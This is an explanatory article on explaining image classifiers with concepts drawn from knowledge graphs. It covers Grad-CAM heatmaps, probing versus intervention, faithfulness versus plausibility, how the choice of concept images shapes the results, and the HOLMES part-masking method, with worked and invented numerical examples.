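# Explaining image classifiers with knowledge-graph concepts, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

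## What it means to ask whether a car classifier depends on wheels

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "truck" or "boat". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. The classifier gives no reason for its label. Concept-based explanation methods supply one in terms a person can name. For example, they might attribute the label "car" to the wheels, the windows, or even the road underneath, which isn't part of the car. Some of these methods take their concepts from a knowledge graph, a store of facts such as "car has part wheel", and try to find out which of them made a difference to the label.

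The question of whether a car classifier depends on wheels can mean several things, so people who interpret it differently can seem to disagree when they don't. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how the classifier gets from pixels to a label.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, each layer slides small filters over the grid and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. These responses are called activations, and the grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in late layers to shapes and parts of objects.

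Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *HOLMES*, a method that explains a label through the parts of the object, describe such a network as two functions in a row: a feature extractor that turns the image into a list of activations, and a classifier proper that turns the list into a class. In the simplest arrangement the second function is short enough to write out. The network averages each feature map over all positions, giving one number a₁, a₂ and so on per map, and adds these up with a separate set of weights for each class:

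S(car) = w₁(car)·a₁ + w₂(car)·a₂ + …

S(car) is the score for "car". A last step, the softmax, converts the scores of all the classes into probabilities that sum to one:

p(car) = exp S(car) / [exp S(car) + exp S(truck) + exp S(boat) + …]

The classifier labels an image with the most probable class, so the score for "car" can drop considerably without changing the label. The probability of "car" also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

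### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual first explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that mattered to the prediction. The best-known method is *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It computes how much the chosen class's score, before the softmax, would change if each activation in the last convolutional layer changed slightly. It averages these derivatives over positions to get one weight per feature map, then sums the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the older networks VGG and AlexNet.

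If a heatmap highlights a car's front wheel, the network may be responding to roundness, black rubber, the pattern of spokes, or the strip of tarmac under the tyre. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduced a way of extracting concepts automatically, describes this as a gap between "where" and "what". The gap arises, according to *Visual-TCAV* (2024), because several feature maps can be active in the same region while detecting different patterns. Heatmaps are still good for catching gross errors, such as a car label based on the background. But as Dibitonto and colleagues point out, a sensibly placed heatmap doesn't guarantee that the network is doing the task its builders intended.

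Heatmaps are also poor at showing how much a classifier depends on a region. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tinted the hulls of ships in their training images so that hull colour correlated with the label. They then trained five versions of the classifier, four of them with methods meant to reduce reliance on that correlation. Recolouring the hull flipped 39% of correct predictions in the untreated version and 12% in the best-treated one, yet the share of Grad-CAM's heat on the hull stayed between 0.31 and 0.36 in all five. A reader of the heatmaps would have found the right region each time, but had almost no idea that one classifier relied on it about three times as much as another.

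### Facts about cars, in a graph

Naming the "what" requires a vocabulary, and this is where the knowledge graph comes in. In the simplest definition given by the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), it is a graph whose nodes are entities and whose edges are relationships between them. ConceptNet, a free graph of everyday knowledge, contains these:

- wheel, part of, car
- rim, part of, wheel
- windshield, part of, automobile
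- car, type of, motor vehicle

An ontology adds formal rules about the terms. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, give the example of a rule that "supervised by" holds in only one direction. A similar rule for "part of" would rule out the conclusion that a car is part of its wheel.

Such facts vary in quality. ConceptNet's entry for *en wheel* lists Michigan and "a boat" among the locations of a wheel, along with the trunk of your car. Some collections also score their facts, and one gives *car HasA wheel* a typicality of 0.634. That score is about cars, or about how people describe them. It is not evidence about a particular classifier, which may have learned to recognise cars without using wheels. The graph supplies candidate concepts, and testing is needed to find out whether the classifier depends on them.

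### Five claims

For a given photograph of a car, "wheels matter" could be any of the following.

1. There is a wheel in the image.
2. The network's activations carry information about wheels. In practice, a probe (a small classifier trained on the activations) can tell images with wheels from images without.
3. The score for "car" changes when the wheel changes. This is reliance.
4. The wheel is necessary: take it away and the label changes.
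5. The wheel is sufficient: keep it alone and the label stays.

Four invented classifiers show how these can differ. Each chooses between "car" and "boat", so it picks "car" whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.5. All four receive the same side-on photograph of a car.

| Classifier | Probe accuracy for wheels | p(car), whole photo | p(car), wheels removed | p(car), only wheels kept | Claims that hold |
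|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 1, 2 |
| B | 97% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 97% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 97% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1, 2, 5 |

Classifier A is the worrying case because a probe almost always detects the wheels in a picture from the network's activations, yet its output doesn't depend on them. This can happen when a feature map responds to wheels but the final layer gives it a weight of zero for both "car" and "boat", so removing the wheels changes neither score. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in their survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, that because a probe is trained separately from the network, its success may reflect only a correlation between activations and concept that has no bearing on what the network uses.

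For classifier D, the wheels alone are enough to produce the label, and so is the rest of the car. Removing the wheels therefore doesn't change the label, and a test of whether the classifier relies on them in this photograph comes back negative. This means the claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it.

The first two claims can be tested by looking at images and probing activations. The last three need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the image or the activations and then checking the output again. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) uses the causal theorist Judea Pearl's distinction between "What if I see?", which observation can answer, and "What if I do?", which needs an intervention.

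A real classifier, which Mohammad and Younis tested on 26 types of ship, is close to classifier B. They attributed about 46% of its sensitivity to the hull and the rest to the superstructure, the part above the deck. They then made 476 images by grafting the hull of one type under the superstructure of another. The classifier still predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time and switched to the hull's type 4.8% of the time. Although it was sensitive to hulls, the hull rarely determined its answer when the superstructure was from a different type.

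Single concepts can also mislead where sets of them would not. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties for sets. A set is sufficient for a label if the network still gives that label whenever all the set's concepts remain in the activations, whichever others the experimenter erases. A set is enough to change the label if erasing some or all of its concepts, and no others, can produce a different label. In both cases the sets of interest are the minimal ones, which would lose the property if any concept were removed.

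This notion of sufficiency is stricter than the "only wheels kept" column because the label has to stay the same whichever of the other concepts are kept or removed. The two agree if restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original label, an assumption the paper states explicitly and tests. Testing sets of concepts also helps with classifier B. Its label stays the same when the wheels are removed, and might stay the same when only the windows are removed, but might still change when both are removed. "Wheels are not necessary" would then be true but misleading, because the label would depend on the wheels whenever the windows were missing.

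### Faithful and plausible

"It is a car because it has wheels" calls for caution because it sounds like something a person would say. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language software, but its two terms apply here unchanged. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one property without the other.

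They give a fictional example of an explanation tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using the tool make better decisions because nice-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. So neither user satisfaction nor improved user performance is a test of faithfulness. Asking people to rate the explanation doesn't help either, because if they knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need an explanation.

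Explanations built from a knowledge graph seem especially prone to this problem. They use concepts that people already associate with cars, so they will sound reasonable whether or not anyone has checked them against the classifier. For classifier A, "wheels" would be a plausible but false answer.

Researchers can't read a model's reasoning and compare it with an explanation, so they use indirect tests, such as erasing what the explanation marks as important and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and it treats validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful everywhere, and argued for asking how faithful a method is, for which models and which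 inputs. For example, an explanation that a classifier depends on wheels might be faithful for cars seen from the side but not for cars seen head-on, and it would still be useful if it stated that restriction.

### Car as opposed to what?

All four invented classifiers chose between a car and a boat. Whether a classifier depends on wheels can change if the boat is replaced with another alternative, even for the same network and photograph.

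Suppose a network has three classes and two feature maps, one for wheels and one for windscreens, with average activations of 2 and 1. The weights on these maps are 1.5 and 2 for "car", 1.5 and 0 for "truck", and 0 and 1 for "boat", so the scores are 5 for car, 3 for truck and 1 for boat. Under the softmax, the odds between two classes depend only on the difference between their scores. The odds of car against truck are therefore e², about 7 to 1, and those of car against boat are e⁴, about 55 to 1. Setting the wheel activation to zero changes the scores to 2, 0 and 1. The odds of car against boat fall to under 3 to 1, but those of car against truck stay the same. The wheels contributed three of the five points for "car" but did not help distinguish it from "truck". A Grad-CAM map for "car" would still highlight the wheels, because it is computed from the score of one class.

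ConceptNet lists cars, boats, trucks and planes as types of *en vehicle*, and wheels as parts of wagons, bicycles and skateboards as well as cars. This suggests that wheels can't do much to distinguish cars from the alternatives, because many of those have wheels too.

Measurements on real networks fit the pattern, with some caveats. Mohammad and Younis also audited a classifier that distinguishes 196 car models with 92.4% accuracy. They swapped parts between photographs and measured how often this changed whether the classifier was right. They then subtracted the rate for parts from another car of the same model from the rate for parts from a different model. The difference was 0.48 for the roof and glazing and −0.02, effectively zero, for wheels. But every swap replaced a wheel with another wheel, so the test measured whether wheels differ enough between models to matter, not whether removing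 them would affect the classifier. They had also validated the swapping procedure only on ships. Weaker evidence comes from a walkthrough with an imagined analyst in *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents a tool for browsing concepts. In the walkthrough, windows and car sides had the strongest influence on the car predictions of GoogLeNet, an older Google network, ahead of wheels and headlights, although wheels were among the influential concepts for some vehicles.

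An explanation can fail if it doesn't specify which other class to contrast with. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) explains a class with six small image crops, then checks the explanation by joining the crops into one picture and running it through the network. The crops for Alaskan malamute looked virtually the same as those for Siberian husky, and the network gave the joined picture a probability of only 0.14 for malamute, against 0.37 for Eskimo dog. The crops explained something like "dog of that sort" rather than malamute specifically. Crops chosen to separate malamute from husky raised the malamute probability to 0.50.

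A usable version of the question specifies the alternative and the claim, such as whether removing the wheels from side-on photographs of cars makes this classifier label them "boat".

### Which routes are open

What someone can find out depends a good deal on their access to the network. With query access only, they can submit images and read the outputs, so they can remove or swap parts and see whether the label changes. This tests the last three claims directly, provided the network can sensibly handle the edited images. They still need some way to locate the wheels.

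Researchers with access to the activations can also train probes, look for individual units that respond to wheels, measure how the score changes as the activations move along a "wheel" direction, or erase that direction and observe the effect. Probing alone can't support anything beyond the second claim. Some methods combine the two kinds of access. Dibitonto and colleagues, for example, train part detectors on the network's own features, then hide each part in the image and record the drop in confidence.

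If images are annotated with their contents, such as wheels and a road or a hull and water, we can search for rules that connect those contents to the classifier's labels. Until someone tests these rules by changing an image, they show only that certain contents and labels occur together, not that the classifier depends on those contents.

Finally, if the classifier can be replaced, one option is to train a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from them. This explains the new classifier but not the old one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be verified like any other, so the new model would still need testing.

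## Choosing the concepts and finding images of them

A method that tests named concepts can only return concepts from the list it is given. If "wheel" isn't on the list, the method can't report it, however much the classifier depends on wheels. Methods that use the network's internal activations usually also need example images of each concept, because activations are unlabeled and the examples link the word "wheel" to a pattern of activations.

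### What the graphs hold

The obvious concepts for the class "car" are its parts, but general-purpose graphs contain few facts about parts. WordNet, a database in which linguists have linked over 100,000 word senses, is mostly a hierarchy of types, in which a minivan is a kind of car and a car is a kind of motor vehicle. In *Do Dogs have Whiskers?*, Bhakthavatsalam, Richardson and colleagues (2020) counted 9,098 part-whole facts in WordNet, of which only 1,399 used words that a ten-year-old would know. They built a larger collection, hasPartKB, by using a language model to extract part-whole facts from general statements such as "Dogs have tails". About 90% of the facts in a sample were correct. One error, that a family has a shell, came from a sentence about slugs belonging to families that include snails with shells.

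Chaining part facts together produces many more of them. If a rim is part of a wheel and a wheel is part of a car, then chaining correctly adds that a rim is part of a car. But Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues found that exhaustive chaining expands WordNet's roughly 9,000 part facts to 5.3 million, including "A bedspring is part of a dude ranch". PWKB, an earlier collection, grew to 6.5 million facts mostly through chaining. One of them is that a chiropodist has a liver, which is true, but hardly anyone would think to mention it. In a random sample of 1,000 PWKB facts, only 7.2% had both terms appear together in any sentence of a corpus of 1.7 billion sentences.

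Wikidata, the fact store behind Wikipedia, has over 100 million items, but *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) counts only about 23,000 of them as classes. Wikidata is useful here mainly because its identifiers distinguish apple the fruit from Apple the company, and because it links to a large archive of images.

Wikipedia's own categories form a far bigger hierarchy. In *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues turned it into a graph of 1.86 million categories with only two relations, one linking articles to their categories and the other linking categories to broader ones. The graph is useful for generalising, for example from dishwashers, refrigerators and microwaves to appliances, but it doesn't include objects' parts or typical surroundings. The raw hierarchy also has loops. For example, "1949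 establishments in Asia" is both above and below "1949 establishments in India". To remove the loops, Sarker and colleagues worked down from the top category and discarded any link that led back up. This removed about 2% of the categories and roughly half of the statements placing articles in them.

They then compared the result with SUMO, an expert-built ontology of 4,558 concepts, by searching for rules that separate one type of scene from another. The Wikipedia rules did better in four comparisons and tied in the fifth. The scene types came from the labels in an image collection, so the comparison evaluates the vocabulary without involving a classifier's decisions.

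The remaining option is to ask a language model for the list. Tětková and colleagues object that such lists are unreliable and hard to reproduce, and that language models lack common sense. They had GPT-3 (2020) in mind, and current models are much better at naming the parts of a car. Saving the list also easily fixes the reproducibility problem. Dalal (2024) makes the more lasting objection that a language model adds another opaque component to an explanation meant to reduce opacity.

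| Source | Size | Part-whole facts (in a ten-year-old's vocabulary) | Good for | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | over 100,000 word senses | 9,098 (1,399) | finding broader and narrower classes | most everyday parts; surroundings |
| ConceptNet | over 200,000 concepts | 12,988 (2,164) | parts, materials, properties, uses, locations | consistent quality |
| Wikidata | over 100 million items | not counted | fixing a word's meaning; finding images | classes, relative to its size |
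| Wikipedia hierarchy | 1.86 million categories | none | generalising | parts; surroundings |
| hasPartKB | 50,752 facts | 50,752 (15,200) | everyday parts | other relations |
| Language model | no fixed size | no fixed number | any relation one can ask about | a traceable origin for each entry |

### From "car" to a list of parts

Dibitonto and colleagues, whose method hides parts of the object one at a time, give rules for getting from a class name to a list of parts.

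If the knowledge graph has no entry for a classifier's label, the rule is to use the parts of the nearest broader class in WordNet that has one. For "beach wagon", the label for an estate car in ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), that class would be "car". ConceptNet lists the wheel under "car" but the windshield under "automobile", so synonyms need a query too.

The next rule drops any part that lies entirely inside another part. It drops the rim, for example, because the rim is inside the wheel and hiding the wheel would hide both. But the explanation will then name the wheel even if the classifier is responding to the spokes. Parts that can't be seen, such as the engine under a closed bonnet, are also dropped. Visibility depends on the viewpoint, so the number plate should probably be dropped too for side-on photographs.

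For cars in one labelled dataset, Dibitonto and colleagues chose the concepts window, wheel, headlight, mirror, door, bodywork and licence plate. Applied strictly, the nesting rule would have dropped doors and headlights because they lie within the bodywork, but the researchers settled the list for vehicles by majority vote. The list for buses is identical, so the presence of these parts alone can't explain why a label was "car" and not "bus".

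Their lists for ImageNet contain a clearer mistake. "Freight car" and "passenger car", which in ImageNet are railway vehicles, share a list with convertibles, minivans and sports cars that includes steering wheels, bonnets and number plates. This is probably because the word "car" covers both kinds of vehicle. Someone should read the list before testing anything with it.

### The road is not part of the car

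Suppose a classifier labels almost anything on tarmac as a car because nearly all the cars in its training photographs were on roads. The road surface is a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define the class. However good the knowledge graph is, a query for the parts of a car won't return the road surface, because it isn't one of them.

Testing the parts may give a misleading result, because a patch that hides a part can also hide what is around it. Dibitonto and colleagues mention that the patch they use to hide an animal's legs can include some of the ground. A patch over a wheel could likewise cover the road under the tyre. If the score for "car" then fell because the road was missing, the fall would look like evidence that the classifier uses wheels.

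Dalal complains that explanation methods rely on categories chosen by people and assume, without evidence, that these suit the network. One response is to widen the choice of concepts by querying other relations. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists "is close to" alongside "is part of" among the relations that explanations could draw on. ConceptNet includes locations, which might supply "road" or "car park", but people have to query for them. Tětková and colleagues query ConceptNet for types, materials, properties and parts, but not locations. Dibitonto and colleagues use only parts and suggest other relations as future work.

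Even a complete set of locations would only help with shortcuts that match general knowledge, such as using roads to recognize cars. A shortcut depends on what happened to be in one set of photographs, and knowing where cars usually are wouldn't help anyone guess that a dealer's watermark was in the corner of every car picture.

The alternative is to get the candidates from the images. ACE, a method described by Tětková and colleagues, cuts the images of a class into segments and groups the similar ones. If tarmac appears under most of the cars, it should form its own group without anyone having to think of it beforehand. The drawback, according to Lee and colleagues, is that some groups may make no sense to people, and someone still has to name the ones that do.

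The knowledge graph can also be used after the concepts are found. *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo, 2024) proposes extracting concepts from the network first, then using graphs to find the relations among them. For a car classifier, this could show that "wheel" is part of a car and "tarmac" isn't, which would make tarmac a possible shortcut to test.

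### Turning an entry into example images

Once "wheel" is on the list, we need pictures with and without wheels. Tětková and colleagues built an interactive tool for this, which works as follows:

1. The user types a word and picks a meaning. "House" brings up the building, the television drama, the dance music and the lower house of the US Congress.
2. The tool shows sample images. If they don't match what the user had in mind, the user can move up the graph to "building" or down to "cottage".
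3. The user can add narrower concepts for variety, each tied to its own Wikidata identifier.
4. The tool downloads images from Wikimedia Commons, the archive linked to Wikidata, that have a tag for the chosen item or for anything that falls under it. These are the positive examples.
5. Random images from unrelated classes serve as the negative examples.

This usually gives more images than a standard labelled dataset. The tool found 31,158 images of cats, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, but only 128 of tow trucks. The researchers checked the images by training concept activation vectors, which are directions in the network's activations that separate positive examples from negative ones. Vectors trained on Wikimedia images were more accurate than those trained on Pascal images for four concepts out of five, when each was tested on held-out images from its own source. For some concepts,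 accuracy was low and erratic with 30 or 50 positive examples, and it became stable above about 200.

Images of parts are harder to collect than images of whole objects. Dibitonto and colleagues searched the web for each part with the name of the whole in front, such as "sorrel head" for the head of a sorrel, a chestnut horse. When they downloaded too many results, the later images showed plants, because sorrel is also a herb. Searches for the head of a small animal, such as a butterfly, tended to return images of the whole animal. On average, they collected about 450 images per part and had about 320 left after removing duplicates and outliers.

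Random negative examples are also a weak point when the concept is part of an object. If most pictures of wheels also show much of the car, and the negative examples show cats and bottles, a vector could separate the two sets by detecting cars. Pictures of cars with the wheels out of view would make better negatives. Tětková and colleagues didn't run into this problem because they tested whole objects and activities.

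They also tested whether the network's activations are organised like the graph. They took narrower concepts under "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle" and drew them in threes, with exactly two from the same group, such as a minivan, a tow truck and an apple. They then recorded which two concept vectors were most similar. Random guessing would pick the related pair a third of the time. Related pairs were the most similar about 90% of the time for fruit and motor vehicles and about 60% for sport, while unrelated pairs were the most similar about 10% of the time.

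This is good evidence that related concepts have similar vectors, but minivans and tow trucks also look alike and appear on similar roads, so a network could reach this arrangement without learning anything like the graph's definitions. Lee and colleagues show that a hierarchy recovered from the last layer of one image network grouped classes by how similar their typical backgrounds look, while WordNet grouped them by zoological classification. Agreement with the graph also doesn't show that the classifier uses any of these concepts to choose a label.

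### The same classifier, explained with different images

The choice of example images can change the explanation even when the classifier and the method stay the same. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence. It explains a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene twice, each time with a different probe dataset. A probe dataset is a collection of concept-labelled images that an explanation method runs the classifier on. The two datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

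They tried three methods on each dataset. The simplest fits a weighted sum of the concepts present in an image to the classifier's predictions. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", they were field and plant with ADE20k, but tyre, sky and dog with Pascal. But for "auto showroom", car came first with both.

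The second method labels individual units in the network with the concepts they respond to. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels with the two datasets. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The third method used concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that a detector could learn reasonably well from either dataset. The researchers compared each concept's two vectors, one from each dataset, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.078, so a concept's two vectors were typically close to right angles. The similarity was 0.006 for "bag" and 0.267 for "ceiling". The researchers suspect that the datasets' different content explains the low similarity. For example, 12% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images.

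Later work has confirmed the problem and partly explained it. Tětková and colleagues trained vectors for the same concept on Wikimedia and on Pascal images, and the similarity between the two was 0.15 to 0.35 in networks without task-specific training and 0.2 to 0.5 in networks with it. Vectors trained with different random sets of negative examples from the same source were much more similar, at 0.7 to 0.85.

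That smaller kind of variation is easy to reduce. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the vectors falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But adding more examples won't help if they are the wrong kind of image. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that a vector can depend strongly on the kind of images chosen, often arbitrarily, to represent the absence of the concept.

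Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. If a car classifier was trained on images from dashboard cameras, its wheel examples should come from dashboard cameras too. They note that this is hard because few large datasets have concept labels. *CoProNN* (2024) addresses the shortage by generating the examples with a text-to-image model. To explain the class "snake", for example, the prompt "elongated chequered reptile" gives more relevant pictures than a general collection of chequered things. The same approach could produce pictures of wheels on cars seen from the side, though generated pictures may differ from photographs in ways that affect the activations.

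### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first detects the bed and then uses it to recognise the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this assumption is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms.

To measure this, they trained a simple detector for each concept on the features of an existing image network. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the larger collection that contains both ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. The gap was wider on a dataset of bird species, with 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

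They also looked at the explanations that a method called IBD gave for ten randomly chosen scenes. For every scene, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from toilet at 39.9% down to screen door at 9.6%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the scene classes had a whole network trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a simple detector built on features learned for another task. Using features from a network trained on the scenes instead made no significant difference, which partly addresses this concern. Small or rarely labelled objects may still score badly because their detectors had too little to learn from.

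The test is still a sensible filter, and it takes little computation. If a detector can't find wheels using the classifier's own features, there is little support for an explanation that mentions wheels. But passing the test doesn't prove much. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### How many concepts people can use

Explanation methods of the time used large vocabularies, with 1,197 concepts in one, 660 in another and 112 in a third. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people could handle. They recruited 125 participants online, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

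Each participant saw ten photographs and, for each one, ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. The researchers used the ticks to score four possible classes and took the highest-scoring class as the prediction of the classifier's output. A separate group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Classifier's label predicted correctly |
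|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs where the explanation matched the classifier when given the true concepts, so participants who ticked every concept correctly would have made only correct predictions. Participants' mistakes about what was in the picture reduced their accuracy by about a third. They also did barely better than people who just looked at examples, and the difference was small compared with the variation between participants.

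The researchers then showed participants how much of the classifier's behaviour each length of explanation could account for, and asked which length they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers based their upper limit of 32 on these preferences, not on prediction accuracy, which hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and was not tested with more. They note that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

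Later papers have mostly adopted the advice. *CoProNN* recommends a small set of intuitive, easily learnable concepts. Canizales and colleagues checked their explanations against the limit and found that most had eight concepts or fewer. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) adds a reason based on faithfulness rather than on readers' limits. For four methods that discover concepts automatically, finding more concepts improved faithfulness little or made it worse on at least one measure. For two others, faithfulness improved and then levelled off.

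A short list is more likely to leave out the road, but the list for testing can be longer than the list in the explanation. Someone could test a hundred concepts, including surroundings and anything that recurs in the training images, and report the eight with the largest effects. Testing that many will turn up accidents like the dog in the corn field, so they would need to test those eight again on new images.

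## Removing a named part from the image and measuring the change

One way to find out whether a classifier relies on wheels is to edit the wheels out of a photograph and run the classifier again. If p is the probability of "car" before the edit and p′ the probability after it, the percentage drop is

drop = 100 · (p − p′) / p

A fall from 0.90 to 0.54, for instance, is a 40% drop. That would be evidence that the classifier relies on the wheels, but not that the wheels are necessary for the label.

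Two systems automate this test. HOLMES, whose part lists appeared in the previous section, covers each part with grey. OCCAM, from May 2026, uses a language model to choose the concepts, paints them out of the image, and stores the results in a knowledge graph. HOLMES needs access to the network's activations to find the parts, while OCCAM needs only query access.

### Greying out a car's parts

For cars, Dibitonto and colleagues test the seven parts given earlier, which include wheels, headlights and bodywork. HOLMES works as follows:

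1. It trains a part detector. The detector reuses the classifier's own feature extractor, unchanged, and adds a new final stage that sorts pictures into the seven parts. The training pictures are crops from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects and their parts.
2. It grades the detector on held-out crops with an F1 score for each part. This runs from 0 to 1, and is high for "wheel" only if the detector finds most wheels and seldom mistakes anything else for one.
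3. It runs the detector on the whole photograph and computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for "wheel".
4. It turns the heatmap into a mask by keeping the pixels above the 83rd percentile, which are the hottest 17%.
5. It fills the mask with grey, the average colour of ImageNet's photographs, and runs the original classifier on the result.
6. After doing this for each part separately, it reports the parts with a drop above 10% and an F1 score above 0.7.

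The second threshold exists because a drop means little if the detector can't find the part. In one photograph of a jaguar, the detector's masks for feet and legs included vegetation and other parts of the animal. Its F1 scores for both were too low, so HOLMES left them out and reported the fur and the tail. HOLMES also left out the head, but there the heatmap was blank, so it had nothing to grey out and recorded a drop of zero. That zero doesn't show that the classifier ignores heads, because the effect of removing the head was never tested.

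Dibitonto and colleagues ran HOLMES on VGG16, a network from the mid-2010s. They used PASCAL-Part in one experiment. In another, they used ImageNet classes and pictures of the parts from web searches.

| | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes tested | 13 | 81 |
| Visible parts per class, average | about 4 | about 7 |
| Detector F1, average | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Drop from greying out one part, average | 49% | 42% |
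| Drop from the most important part in each image, average | 82% | 73% |

Greying out a single part cut the classifier's confidence roughly in half. The part detectors did worse as the number of parts grew, and vehicles on ImageNet tend to have more than eight. The detectors' average F1 was 0.70 and the threshold was 0.7, so HOLMES must have discarded many ImageNet parts because their detectors were weak, whether or not the classifier relied on those parts.

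Finding a part in the whole photograph was harder than recognising it in a crop. The researchers compared each heatmap with the box people had drawn around the part, and computed how often a pixel inside the box was hotter than a pixel outside it. Random heatmaps would score 0.5. HOLMES averaged 0.74, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the whole object. For car parts it scored 0.68, the second lowest of the 13 classes, compared with 0.62 for the map of the whole car. The "wheel" mask on a car therefore probably covers a good deal besides the wheel.

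Among vehicles, doors, wheels and windows had the greatest effect on the classifier. This ranking is weaker evidence about wheels than it seems. It is based on how often a part was among the five with the largest average drops for its class, and nearly every vehicle has wheels, so wheels had more chances to appear than sirens did. Some classes also list five or fewer parts, so any wheels listed were automatically in the top five. The list for "streetcar" has only handlebar, wheels and platform, and the one for "mobile home" has five parts, including doors, wheels and windows. The ranking pools many kinds of vehicle, so it has no separate figure for car wheels.

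HOLMES is best read as an early demonstration that the steps can be combined. Its results come from one old network, and the researchers left newer designs to future work.

### Every mask covers a sixth of the photograph

Because HOLMES sets the mask's threshold at the 83rd percentile of the heatmap, the mask covers about 17% of the photograph whatever the size of the part, unless the heatmap is blank. For VGG16, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 8,500 pixels, the area of a square about 92 pixels wide. A headlight in a side-on photograph might be only 15 pixels across. Its mask would probably also cover much of the front of the car, and HOLMES would attribute the whole drop in score to the headlight. The bodywork, by contrast, may fill far more of the photograph than its mask covers.

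The masks for different parts must also overlap, because seven masks of 17% add up to 119% of the photograph. If they all fall mostly on the car, they overlap heavily. The list for "ambulance" has 12 parts, so its masks would cover the average pixel twice. Dibitonto and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring parts can get very similar masks, as the legs and hooves of a horse did. When that happens, the drops for the two parts measure nearly the same thing.

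They chose 17% by trying percentiles from 75 to 90 on the training images and keeping the one that best balanced several measures of how the classifier's score responds to removing or restoring pixels. They didn't try to match the size of any part.

A comparison with random masks of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the wheel. The experimenter greys out 17% of the same photograph in many random places, using patches as compact as the real mask, and averages the drops. It helps to do this separately on the car and on the background. Here is an invented result:

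| What the grey covers | p(car) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| The "wheel" mask | 0.50 | 44% |
| Random places on the car, average | 0.54 | 40% |
| Random places off the car, average | 0.81 | 10% |

Covering the wheel causes a drop of 44%, but covering a random sixth of the photograph that lies on the car causes a drop of 40%, which leaves about 4 points for the wheel in particular. If the random masks on the car had caused a drop of only 15%, the same 44% would be good evidence of reliance on wheels. The last row combines the disturbance from a grey patch with any reliance on the background, and neither has anything to do with wheels.

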